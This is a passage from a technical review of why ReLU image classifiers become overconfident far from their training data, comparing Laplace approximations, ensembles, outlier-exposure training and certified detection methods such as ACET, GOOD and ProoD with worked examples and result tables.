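Here $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance, which is the variance in the Gaussian's narrowest direction. The bound on the right comes from the last-layer theorem of Kristiadi and colleagues. If the feature layers have no offsets, confidence rises towards its limit in the last region of the ray, so it never exceeds the limit there.

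The theorem assumes two classes and Gaussian weights. A second theorem covers uncertainty in all layers but also requires the linearisation. The ceiling on confidence comes from the spread of the weights, so the Gaussian doesn't have to come from Bayesian inference. Kristiadi and colleagues also used a Gaussian of equal width in every direction, ignoring the loss curvature. Confidence still levelled off below 100%, although the predictions near the training data lost their structure.

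The smallest example has one feature, equal to $\alpha$, whose weight has a mean of 2. The formula gives these confidences.

| $\alpha$ | Fixed weight | Weight variance 0.25 | Weight variance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 87% | 78% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 98.8% | 82% |
| 10 | above 99.9999% | 99.8% | 83% |
| limit | 100% | 99.8% | 83% |

With a variance of 0.25, the confidence has a ceiling, as the theorem guarantees, but for a user 99.8% is hardly different from certainty.

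Each sampled network is an ordinary ReLU network, so its confidence in one class approaches 100% far from the data. The average confidence therefore approaches the share of sampled networks that predict the more common class. In the example, a network predicts the first class if its weight is positive, which happens for 84% of the samples when the variance is 4 and for 99.997% when it is 0.25. The formula gives 83% for the first case, which is close, and 99.8% for the second, which is too low. The theorem bounds only the approximate confidence, so the exact average can exceed the bound, as it does here.

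More features can make the guarantee weaker still. Suppose 100 features all grow equally fast, and their weights are independent with a mean of 2 and a variance of 4. The sum of the weights has 100 times the mean of one weight but only 10 times the standard deviation, because independent deviations partly cancel. The limit of $z$ therefore rises from 1.6 to 16, and the confidence from 83% to 99.99999%.

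### What determines the width of the Gaussian

In a direction where the loss has curvature $h$, the weights have variance $\sigma_0^2/(1+\sigma_0^2 h)$, where $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the prior. A wider prior increases this variance and lowers the confidence. But the variance can't exceed $1/h$, so even an infinitely wide prior leaves little uncertainty about a weight that the data determine well.

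For example, suppose a feature equals 1 in 1,000 training examples, of which 990 belong to the first class. With a wide prior, the trained weight is about 4.6, which gives the correct 99%. The curvature is $1{,}000 \times 0.99 \times 0.01 = 9.9$, so the variance is at most 0.10, and a negative weight is more than 14 standard deviations from the mean. When the feature grows to 1,000, nearly every sampled network is therefore certain of the first class. The data justify a weight of 4.6 for a feature value of 1, but they don't justify assuming that the logit keeps growing linearly with the feature, and a distribution over the weight can't represent uncertainty about that assumption.

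The width also depends on how the network is parameterized. Multiplying a feature by 10 and dividing its last-layer weight by 10 leaves every prediction of the trained network unchanged. If the data barely constrain this weight, its variance stays at the prior value, say 4. In the one-feature example, the mean weight then falls from 2 to 0.2, and the confidence far from the training data falls from 83% to 54%. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* lists this dependence as another problem with Laplace approximations and notes that it can make them unstable.

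Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance after training, looking for a value that gave high probabilities to the correct labels of held-out pictures and high entropy on uniform noise. A very large variance would have lowered confidence on valid pictures as well, and choosing it by the likelihood of valid pictures would have ignored everything far from the data. The tuning set only one number, which isn't enough to memorise noise images, but it used information about noise before the test with scaled noise, so the results don't rely on valid data alone.

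### Noise that is 2,000 times too bright

The main test scaled 2,000 uniform noise images by a factor of 2,000, far beyond the median factors of 1.5 to 28 that Hein and colleagues needed to reach 99.9% confidence. In the table, the diagonal version gives every weight in the network its own independent Gaussian. The Kronecker-factored version also covers all layers, but uses two small matrices per layer to describe the correlations between that layer's weights. The table gives mean confidence on the scaled noise, with the AUROC for telling valid images from noise in brackets.

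| Training set | Fixed weights | Last layer | All layers, diagonal | All layers, Kronecker-factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% (0.1) | 99.9% (9.6) | 84.9% (53.7) | 55.6% (97.3) |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% (10.9) | 17.4% (100.0) | 60.7% (89.6) | 61.8% (87.6) |
| SVHN | 98.7% (11.9) | 27.5% (99.6) | 60.8% (92.8) | 62.4% (94.0) |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% (2.8) | 5.9% (99.9) | 41.5% (84.2) | 37.1% (84.2) |

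The last-layer method worked very well on the colour datasets. Its 17.4% confidence on scaled noise for CIFAR-10 is close to the minimum of 10%, so the average prediction of the sampled networks was spread almost evenly over the ten classes. On MNIST the method barely helped, and scaled noise usually got a higher confidence than a real digit. The diagonal version was barely better than guessing at telling noise from digits, and only the Kronecker-factored version separated them.

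"Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks" nevertheless states that "all the Bayesian methods perform well" on the scaled noise. This is true for three of the four datasets. According to an appendix, the last-layer method is less effective on MNIST, possibly because the Gaussian is too narrow there. The theorem guarantees almost nothing when the Gaussian is too narrow. It also doesn't directly cover these results, because the networks have more than two classes, but the argument about votes applies to any number of classes.

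In a separate test with two classes, the last-layer method did better on MNIST too. Kristiadi and colleagues took the two classes of each dataset that were hardest to tell apart and multiplied the noise by 100. Mean confidence on the noise fell from about 99% or more to between 51% and 68%. But some of this protection came with reduced coverage of valid pictures, on which mean confidence fell from 99.9% to 79.4% for the two MNIST digits and from 94.5% to 66.7% for the CIFAR-100 pair. Confidence can't be lower than 50% with two classes, so at most 74% of the valid MNIST pictures and 42% of the valid CIFAR-100 pictures could have been above Gal and Smith's threshold of 90%.

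The Gaussian helped less on ordinary unfamiliar images. When a CIFAR-10 network was given house numbers from SVHN, the last-layer method lowered mean confidence from 62.5% to 45.9% but raised the AUROC only from 95.8% to 96.4%. Kristiadi and colleagues also searched for noise images that produced high confidence, but they ran the search on the network with fixed weights, so the results don't show how the average of the sampled networks would respond to images found by searching against it.

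Last-layer methods remain popular because they take little computation. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, names two limitations. A single Gaussian describes only one of the many solutions that training could have found, and the method ignores uncertainty about the features. The second limitation is why these methods can't detect a perfect metamer. The survey also describes a newer variant that trains the last layer's distribution together with the network and computes the averaged prediction in a single pass. Applying dropout only to the last layer improves on plain softmax but gives only part of the benefit of using dropout throughout the network or using an ensemble.

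Recent tests of Laplace methods mostly use inputs closer to the training data. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports better results for its low-rank covariances on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and *VOLTA* (2026) cites a study of medical images in which a last-layer Laplace approximation was competitive. Hoffmann and Klein's forecasts for Alzheimer's patients are closer to the theorem's setting, because time keeps increasing. In those forecasts, averaging over the last layer alone still left large calibration errors.

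### Variance that grows with the cube of the distance

Confidence levels off above the minimum because the mean logit and its standard deviation grow at the same rate. If the standard deviation grew faster, $z$ would go to zero. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) make it grow faster by adding to each logit a zero-mean random function made of infinitely many ReLU features.

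With a single input $x$, the features are $\max(0, x - c)$, with their kinks $c$ spread evenly from zero to infinity, and each has a small independent Gaussian weight. At a given $x$, only the features with kinks below $x$ are active. Each contributes a variance proportional to $(x-c)^2$, and adding up the contributions gives

$$\sigma^2\int_0^x (x-c)^2\,dc = \frac{\sigma^2 x^3}{3}$$

With finitely many features, $x$ eventually passes the last kink and no more features become active. The variance then grows only with $x^2$, as in any finite ReLU network. If there are infinitely many features, the number of active ones keeps growing with $x$, so the variance grows with $x^3$.

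A mirrored set of features covers negative inputs. For images, the method averages this variance over all pixels, so one extreme pixel is enough to add uncertainty. The added variance is almost zero near the origin, so if the data are first centred and scaled to lie there, the random function hardly changes predictions on valid images, and the trained network can stay as it is.

Far from the data, the mean logits grow with $\alpha$ and the standard deviation with $\alpha^{3/2}$. The ratio of mean to standard deviation shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, so $z$ tends to 0 and the confidence to 50% with two classes. For $K$ classes, the theorem guarantees that every class probability tends to $1/K$ along every ray, assuming a Gaussian over the weights, the linearisation and a multi-class version of the formula for $z$. Exact averaging would give the same limit, because the added functions are independent,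 have the same variance for every class and eventually dominate the logits, so each class has the highest logit equally often. Each sample still gives one class a probability near 1, and all the uncertainty comes from disagreement between samples. With ten classes, the mutual information tends to $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats, far above the 0.545 nats that the theorem of Gal and Smith would require.

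The return to low confidence can be slow. In the one-feature example with a weight variance of 0.25, adding the random function with $\sigma^2 = 1$ gives a confidence of 86% at $\alpha = 1$, which rises to about 93% at 3, then falls to 84% at 10, 63% at 100 and 54% at 1,000. With a smaller $\sigma^2$, confidence would stay high up to much larger $\alpha$.

When test images were scaled, confidence under the last-layer Laplace approximation again stayed far above 10% on MNIST. With the random function, the network's confidence reached the minimum at a fairly small scaling factor on all four datasets.

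The theorem is of little use for static with valid pixel values, because the added variance depends on the distance from the centre of the data, not from the nearest training picture. A garbage input near that centre gets almost no added variance. Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that the basic method has a minimal effect there, so they add random functions that take hidden-layer activations as input. An unusual picture may be close to the data in pixel space but produce unusual activations.

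Kristiadi and colleagues tested this extended version on five sets of unfamiliar pictures per dataset. The table gives the average FPR@95, for which lower is better. In one version, they set the widths of the random functions using only valid pictures, and in the other they also used noise made by permuting and blurring pictures.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
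| Fixed weights | 28.2% | 38.9% | 17.8% | 72.2% |
| Ensemble | 23.0% | 51.0% | 11.3% | 74.7% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 24.8% | 29.8% | 15.7% | 69.5% |
| With random functions, tuned on valid pictures | 3.9% | 29.6% | 13.8% | 65.8% |
| With random functions, also tuned on noise | 3.6% | 24.2% | 9.6% | 63.0% |

The large gain on MNIST doesn't require tuning on noise images, but the gain on CIFAR-10 does. On CIFAR-100, the best version still accepts 63% of the unfamiliar pictures. Tuning on noise made the calibration on valid pictures slightly worse. Tuning on small ImageNet photographs, which resemble the training pictures more than noise does, improved detection further but worsened calibration more. Kristiadi and colleagues explain that one width per layer can't produce high variance on unfamiliar pictures and low variance on valid ones when the two lie close together.

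### Ensembles and dropout far from the data

Ensembles and dropout also average several ReLU networks, and Ulmer and Cinà prove that their uncertainty too settles at a fixed level as one feature of the input grows without limit, as in the single-network result. Each network eventually stays in one of its own linear regions, where its softmax output levels off. The gradients of the networks' probabilities therefore tend to zero, and so does the gradient of their average.

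The theorem covers four scores: the highest average probability, the variance of the class probabilities across the networks, the entropy of the average probabilities, and the mutual information. All four are continuous functions of the networks' probabilities, so they stop changing when the probabilities do. An input a million times outside the normal range therefore gets almost the same score as one a thousand times outside it.

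The proof assumes that no entry of the final matrix $V$ is zero in any of the networks, which rules out a decision boundary parallel to the growing feature. About 6% of the points in one plotted example violated this condition. The score converges along a ray even without the condition, because a softmax of linear functions always has a limit. But the condition doesn't guarantee the stronger claim that the score becomes flat in every direction. If the two logits are $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 2x_2$, no entry is zero, but the probabilities depend on $x_2$ however large $x_1$ becomes. The stronger claim also requires a single class with the steepest slope, as in the theorem of Hein and colleagues.

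A fixed level of uncertainty can still be high. Suppose an ensemble has five networks, each certain of one of two classes. If all five agree, the confidence is 100% and the mutual information is zero. If one disagrees, the confidence is 80% and the mutual information is 0.50 nats. If they split three to two, the values are 60% and 0.67 nats. One disagreeing network is therefore enough to satisfy Gal and Smith's condition of 0.325 nats. Ulmer and Cinà's theorem proves that an ensemble's uncertainty can't keep increasing with distance from the training data, although they would expect a reliable detector's uncertainty to do so. The theorem doesn't determine how often the networks disagree, so it doesn't prove that ensembles are overconfident far from the data.

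The tests used two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. A single network, a dropout network and an ordinary ensemble all had large open regions of constant certainty that extended far beyond the data. An anchored ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ, had much less of this because its networks disagreed in more places.

The theorem applies to each network sampled from a Laplace approximation, just as it applies to each member of an ensemble. Unlike with an ensemble, the designer can make the sampled networks disagree more by widening the Gaussian. The theorem does not apply to the random function with cubic variance, because no finite set of linear regions describes that function.

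### Disagreement in larger networks

If disagreement keeps confidence low, it matters whether larger networks disagree more or less. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found that in many cases larger networks disagree less, even though a network with more weights can fit the same data in more ways. They varied the width of fully connected networks with two hidden layers and the number of training pictures, and measured the mutual information for ensembles of ten networks and for dropout.

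On MNIST, wider networks disagreed less at every training set size. On CIFAR-10 the pattern was more complicated, but mutual information was surprisingly low for large networks with little training data, where uncertainty should be highest. When these networks were used to distinguish CIFAR-10 pictures from house numbers, the AUROC fell below 50%, so the house numbers typically got the lower uncertainty. The same happened with small networks and a lot of data, and Fellaji and Pennerath have no explanation for this. Large size alone doesn't make detection fail, since it worked well for large networks with large training sets.

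*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) gives a possible explanation. When someone splits a large ensemble into groups and averages the predictions within each group, the averages approach the same expected prediction as the groups get larger, so the disagreement between groups tends to zero. Kirsch confirmed this with 24 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, the mutual information on images of house numbers collapsed and the AUROC slowly declined.

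Kirsch suggests that a wide network may behave like an ensemble, because its layers average over many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then resemble an ensemble of ensembles. On MNIST, wider networks had lower mutual information, both on digits and on unfamiliar pictures. Kirsch also extracted ten subnetworks from one very wide network. Each classified digits well, and they disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks. He doesn't claim that this proves the explanation. A similar extraction from large ImageNet models gave mixed results.

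*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) shows that, for models that train only the last layer on top of random features, an infinite ensemble makes the same predictions as a single infinitely wide model. The variance between the members' predictions then measures how far they typically are from the wider model's. This variance matches a Bayesian measure of uncertainty only under strong independence assumptions.

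Mutual information can fall without confidence rising. In Kirsch's grouping experiment, the overall average of all 24 networks stays the same, so their joint confidence on a picture doesn't change. The disagreement moves from between the groups to within them. In the MNIST test, the AUROC improved slightly as the networks became wider, whether Kirsch used mutual information or the entropy of the average.

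This reassurance may not hold for scaled inputs. A wide ReLU network outputs one set of logits, and its softmax becomes certain far along a ray, however diverse its units are. The averaging inside such a network happens before the softmax, whereas an ensemble averages probabilities after it. If two subnetworks have logit gaps of $+3\alpha$ and $-\alpha$, averaging their probabilities gives about 50% for large $\alpha$, but averaging their logits leaves a gap of $\alpha$, so the probability tends to 100%. If wider networks also agree more often on the winning class, an ensemble of them will be overconfident in more directions. The experiments with wide networks used ordinary unfamiliar pictures, so they don't show how often this happens.

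## Training a network to be unsure on noise

Kristiadi and colleagues used noise images only after training, to set the width of a Gaussian around the weights. Hein and colleagues used noise images during training, to teach an ordinary ReLU network with a single set of weights to give every class the same probability on noise. In one version they trained on the noise images as drawn, and in another they searched near each noise image and trained on the image with the most confident prediction they could find.

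### Sampled noise and worst-case noise

The first scheme is called CEDA, for confidence enhancing data augmentation. It adds a second term to the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_k \log p_k(z)\Big]$$

The new term is the average log confidence on noise images $z$. With ten classes, it is 0 if the network is certain of a label and reaches its minimum of −2.3 when it gives every class a probability of 10%. Hein and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$, so half the images in each training batch are noise.

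The second scheme, ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training), replaces each noise image with the worst image in its neighbourhood:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_{\lVert u - z\rVert_\infty \leq 0.3}\;\max_k \log p_k(u)\Big]$$

The condition under the first maximum allows every pixel value to change by up to 0.3. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a deep network, so ACET takes 40 gradient steps to raise the confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.0075 per step, and trains on the resulting image.

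Half of the noise images are training pictures with their pixels shuffled, and the other half are uniform noise. Hein and colleagues blur both kinds with a Gaussian filter 1 to 2.5 pixels wide, which makes them look cloudy instead of grainy, and then stretch the contrast so that the values again span 0 to 1.

They tested the networks on new noise generated in the same way, and on noise that a 200-step search had adjusted, within the same radius of 0.3, to raise the networks' confidence. The table gives the mean confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks, with the AUROC in brackets.

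| Test images | Normal training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (valid) | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% (82.7) | 10.0% (100.0) | 10.0% (100.0) |
| Optimised noise | 100.0% (3.5) | 98.5% (3.2) | 11.2% (99.9) |
| SVHN house numbers | 80.0% (85.0) | 32.7% (97.8) | 26.3% (98.1) |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% (85.6) | 76.1% (85.0) | 76.4% (85.2) |
| Classrooms | 73.8% (87.2) | 73.5% (86.4) | 74.5% (85.8) |
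| ImageNet, without similar classes | 75.7% (85.8) | 74.9% (85.3) | 74.4% (85.9) |
| CIFAR-10 altered to flip the label | 100.0% (3.4) | 100.0% (1.4) | 63.3% (51.2) |

The test error was 8.87% with normal training, 8.87% with CEDA and 8.44% with ACET, so neither scheme made the network worse at its original task.

On new noise, CEDA reached the lowest possible confidence, but a search within 0.3 of the same noise raised its confidence to 98.5%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of valid pictures, 98.3% of the optimised noise images passed with CEDA, compared with 0.8% with ACET. Training on samples had lowered CEDA's confidence at typical points but left peaks between them. A test using only random draws would have missed these peaks and rated the two schemes as equal.

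The other datasets mostly show the same pattern.

| Training set | Optimised noise: normal | CEDA | ACET | Test error: normal / CEDA / ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 10.2% | 16.2% | 0.51% / 0.74% / 0.66% |
| SVHN | 100.0% | 94.6% | 10.1% | 3.53% / 3.50% / 3.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100.0% | 98.5% | 1.3% | 31.97% / 32.74% / 32.24% |

On MNIST, training on sampled noise was enough, and CEDA did slightly better than ACET. Digits differ so much from cloudy noise that the network may have found a simple way to separate them that also works for noise between the samples.

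### What the training left unchanged

An ACET network is still piecewise affine, so its confidence tends to 100% as an image's scaling factor grows without limit. ACET raised the median factor at which uniform noise reached 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, but left it at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. The table gives the ACET results for all four datasets, including the share of images that still got more than 95% confidence after clipping to valid pixel values. With normal training, that share was at least 98.7% on every dataset.

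| Training set | Median factor for 99.9% | Clipped images with over 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | $3.0 \cdot 10^{15}$ | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 49.8 | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.3 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 0.0% |

CIFAR-100 is the most instructive case because training removed the confident labels inside the valid range, but the network's predictions reached full confidence just as early outside it, where ACET had never searched. The 0.0% for MNIST is weaker evidence than it seems, because at a factor of $10^{15}$ clipping turns practically every noise image completely white, so at least half of the test images were identical.

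The noise recipe may explain the failure on SVHN. A factor of 50 makes 98% of the clipped values white. But the contrast stretch gives every noise image in training at least one value of 0, which ACET's search can raise only to 0.3. An all-white image therefore lies outside every neighbourhood the network trained on.

Training on noise also barely lowered confidence on most pictures that resemble the training pictures. Mean confidence on CIFAR-100 was 76.4% both before and after ACET, and the figures for classrooms and ImageNet hardly changed. House numbers were an exception, falling from 80.0% to 26.3%. Confidence also fell on adversarial examples with small perturbations, although ACET never trains on them. It still didn't distinguish them from valid pictures, since the AUROC was 51.2%, about what guessing would give.

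### Photographs instead of noise

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used real images as the examples on which a network should be unsure. Their loss adds the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the network's prediction on an outlier $x'$:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big], \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

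Like the CEDA term, this term is lowest when all classes get the same probability, so the main difference is the choice of images. For CIFAR-10, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small images from the web, excluding those that also appear in CIFAR.

Ten passes of additional training raised the average AUROC over eight kinds of unfamiliar images from 89.3% to 97.8%. On CIFAR-100 images, where training on noise had made no difference, AUROC rose from 87.9% to 93.3%. A threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar images rejected 34.9% of the valid ones before the additional training and 9.5% afterwards. The classification error rose from 5.16% to 5.27%.

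Variety among the outliers mattered more than their number. A random 50,000 of the web pictures worked almost as well as the full collection, but a CIFAR-100 network that saw only CIFAR-10 pictures as outliers hardly improved. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried using training pictures with added noise as outliers, but the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. Hein and colleagues' result on house numbers suggests that training on noise can sometimes generalise further, perhaps because they blurred the noise.

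Outlier exposure with photographs doesn't fully prevent high confidence on noise, though. In a network for 200 ImageNet classes, it raised the AUROC for Gaussian noise from 33.7%, where noise typically got higher confidence than valid pictures, to 76.5%. For noise with only two possible pixel values, the AUROC rose only from 62.0% to 65.1%.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested adding a separate class for outliers, similar to the class Nguyen and colleagues had added for fooling images. This detected unfamiliar images less well than training the network to spread its probability over the existing classes.

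### Bounding the confidence in a whole neighbourhood

Outlier exposure has the same weakness as CEDA. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) changed the pixels of house-number images by at most 0.01 to raise the confidence of a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, and the AUROC fell from 97.3% to 0.0%. ACET defends against such changes, but its search may miss the worst image. A certified method instead calculates an upper bound on the confidence throughout the neighbourhood.

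The calculation is called interval bound propagation. It starts with the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take, $x - \epsilon$ and $x + \epsilon$, and passes both through the network layer by layer. To get the highest value of a hidden unit, it combines positive weights with the highest inputs and negative weights with the lowest:

$$\overline{h} = \max\big(0,\; W_+\overline{x} + W_-\underline{x} + b\big), \qquad \underline{h} = \max\big(0,\; W_+\underline{x} + W_-\overline{x} + b\big)$$

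Here $W_+$ contains the positive weights and $W_-$ the negative ones.

The network with two hidden units from the section on scaling gives both classes 50% at the input $(6, 6)$. Its logit gap is $0.25h_1 + h_2 - 2$. If each input changes by at most 0.5, $h_1$ stays between 7 and 9 and $h_2$ stays at 0. The gap is then between −0.25 and 0.25, so the confidence is at most 56%.

The bound can be too pessimistic. Around $(2, 2)$, $h_1$ is at most 1 and $h_2$ is at most 0.5, which gives an upper bound of −1.25 on the gap. But $h_1$ reaches 1 only at $(2.5, 2.5)$ and $h_2$ reaches 0.5 only at $(2.5, 1.5)$, so the true maximum is −1.5. Such errors accumulate over the layers, and in a deep network the bound soon becomes useless unless training keeps it small.

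Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, therefore minimise the bound itself on web pictures during training, a method they call GOOD. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3 for MNIST, 0.03 for SVHN and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 limit is about 2.5 of 255 brightness levels, which is hardly visible. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, the CIFAR-10 network's certified maximum confidence was 22.7%.

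GOOD works very well on uniform noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues measure this with a guaranteed AUROC, the chance that an in-distribution picture gets a higher confidence than the certified maximum around a random OOD picture. It was 100.0% on MNIST, 99.8% on SVHN and 99.0% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on MNIST fell from 99.4% to 98.7%. The MNIST network also became appropriately unsure about handwritten letters, with a mean confidence of 27.1%, compared with 91.5% after normal training and 75.0% after ACET. However, the guaranteed AUROC for letters was only 3.3%, because changing each pixel by up to 0.3 can change a letter considerably.

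The drawback is larger on CIFAR-10 because some of the web pictures show CIFAR-10 objects, so forcing low confidence around all of them also lowers it on valid pictures. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore also trained versions that minimise the worst-case confidence bound only for the outliers in each batch where it is already lowest. GOOD also needs fairly shallow networks, because the bounds are too loose in deeper ones.

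ProoD, the method of Meinke and colleagues, avoids both problems by using two networks. A small discriminator estimates the probability $q(x)$ that the picture is valid, and an ordinary deep classifier gives class probabilities $c_k(x)$. The final prediction is

$$p_k(x) = q(x)\,c_k(x) + \frac{1 - q(x)}{K}$$

Even if an attacker pushes the classifier's confidence to 100%, the final confidence cannot exceed $q + (1-q)/K$, so only the discriminator's output $q$ needs a certified bound. With ten classes and $q$ at most 0.2 throughout the neighbourhood, the final confidence is at most 28%.

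Meinke and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as the out-of-distribution data and a perturbation radius of 0.01. GOOD-80 applies the worst-case bound to 80% of the outliers and GOOD-100 to all of them.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 95.0% | 93.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0% |
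| ACET with photographs | 93.4% | 99.3% | 4.6% | 0% |
| GOOD-80 | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| GOOD-100 | 87.0% | 62.6% | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

ProoD barely reduces accuracy or the detection of unaltered pictures. Its protection is modest, because a guaranteed AUROC of 53.3% means that altered house numbers could get a higher confidence than valid pictures nearly half the time. On CIFAR-100 the guarantee was 19.7%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of valid pictures, the attack on the CIFAR-10 network got every house number through, so the certificate would not help a user at that threshold.

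ProoD also removes the high confidence far from the data that remains with ACET. The discriminator's last layer has only negative weights, so its logit is $g = b - \sum_j w_j a_j$, with positive $w_j$ and non-negative ReLU activations $a_j$. Far enough along a ray, each activation changes linearly with distance, and because it can't become negative, it can't decrease. If at least one activation rises, $g$ falls without limit, $q$ tends to 0, and every class probability tends to $1/K$, whatever the classifier does. Meinke and colleagues searched for directions in which $q$ stays high, but $q$ fell to zero in all 100 directions the search produced.

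### How far to trust a failed attack

A network that has learned to be unsure throughout a neighbourhood often has a gradient of exactly zero there, so a gradient-based search for a confident image doesn't move, even if one lies nearby. The 11.2% confidence that ACET reached on optimised noise is therefore only a lower bound on its worst-case confidence.

Meinke and colleagues demonstrated the danger on published networks that other researchers had trained with ACET on web pictures. Those researchers had reported near-perfect detection under attack. Meinke and colleagues attacked the networks with several gradient searches from varied starting points and a method that needs no gradients. The CIFAR-10 network held up fairly well, with AUROCs from 80.5% to 98.3%. The CIFAR-100 network's AUROCs fell to between 0.0% and 2.1%, although its training had allowed changes three times as large as those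 in the attack.

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) replies that certified methods can't compete with adversarially trained ones at the larger radius of 8/255, or about 0.03. Certified methods defend less well against known attacks, but their guarantees also hold against any future attack.

In more recent work, detection still gets much worse under attack. *RODEO* (2025) trains a detector on one CIFAR-10 class at a time and tests whether it recognises the other nine as foreign. Its average AUROC was 87.4% on unaltered pictures, 70.2% under a gradient attack with 1,000 steps and 69.3% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. For the hardest class it fell to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. *HALO* (2025) uses a two-dimensional example to argue that adversarial training on valid data alone doesn't protect detection, and that a network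 has to be trained on attacked versions of both valid inputs and outliers.

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) averages its results over six conditions, one without an attack and five with different attacks. An average can hide a complete failure, since five scores of 95% and one of 5% still give 80%, and a real attacker would choose the attack that works. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) varies the size of the permitted change and attacks each detector's own score. This is a better test, but the attacks use only 40 steps. All four papers deal mainly with natural pictures, so they provide little evidence about static.

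### Listing every point outside the data

Gal and Smith object to a "don't know" class because nobody can list every input outside the data. The same objection applies to training on noise. Worst-case training partly answers it, because each noise example covers a whole neighbourhood instead of a single point.

The neighbourhoods are still far too few to cover the space. With a radius of 0.3, each fills at most $0.6^{784}$ of the box of valid MNIST images, so covering the box would take more than $10^{173}$ of them. ACET uses about six million in 100 passes over the training set. It therefore has to generalise to work on new noise, which it did for noise generated in the same way as the training noise, but not for nearly white images on SVHN. A certificate is also local, since it rules out confident predictions within 0.01 of one chimpanzee image but not elsewhere in the box.

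Training a ReLU network to be unsure on a finite number of bounded neighbourhoods cannot keep its confidence low everywhere outside the input box, because its confidence rises again beyond the last of them. ProoD avoids this problem through the signs of its weights rather than its training examples.

Invariance can greatly reduce the number of neighbourhoods to cover. If a classifier for the spheres depends only on an input's length, 100 intervals of width 0.1 cover the lengths from 0 to 10, except for small gaps around the two valid lengths. The symmetries of pictures help far less, because quarter-turns and mirror images together reduce the $10^{174}$ neighbourhoods by a factor of at most eight, to about $10^{173}$.

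## Classifiers whose confidence falls with distance by construction

Training on noise images makes a network unsure only near those images and others like them. A radial basis function (RBF) network is unsure far from the data without such training, because its logits fade with distance from a set of stored points. If the stored points are the training pictures $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the logit of class $k$ is

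$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l\rVert^2}$$

Training sets the coefficients $\alpha_{kl}$, and $\gamma$ determines how quickly a stored point's influence falls with distance. Far from all the stored points, every logit is close to zero, so the softmax gives all classes nearly the same probability.

### How far an RBF network needs

Hein and colleagues calculated the distance at which this happens. Let $r$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest stored point. Every exponential in the sum is then at most $e^{-\gamma r^2}$. Let $\alpha$ be the sum over all stored points of the absolute differences between two classes' coefficients, for the pair of classes where this sum is largest. No two logits can differ by more than $\delta = \alpha e^{-\gamma r^2}$, and logits this close give no class more than $e^{\delta}/K$. Every class probability therefore lies within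 $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once

$$r^2 \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}\right)$$

With ten classes, $\epsilon = 0.01$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 100$, the inner logarithm is 0.095, the outer one is 6.96, and $r$ must be at least 2.64. Beyond that distance, every class has a probability between 9% and 11%. Coefficients a hundred times larger would increase the distance only to 3.40.

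The choice of $\gamma$ matters much more. Suppose a new MNIST digit lies at a distance of 5 from the nearest stored digit. With $\gamma = 1$, the stored digit contributes a factor of $e^{-25}$, so the network treats the new digit as garbage and coverage collapses. With $\gamma = 0.03$, the factor is 0.47, and the guarantee begins at a distance of 15.2, so it still covers uniform static, which lies at a distance of about 16.

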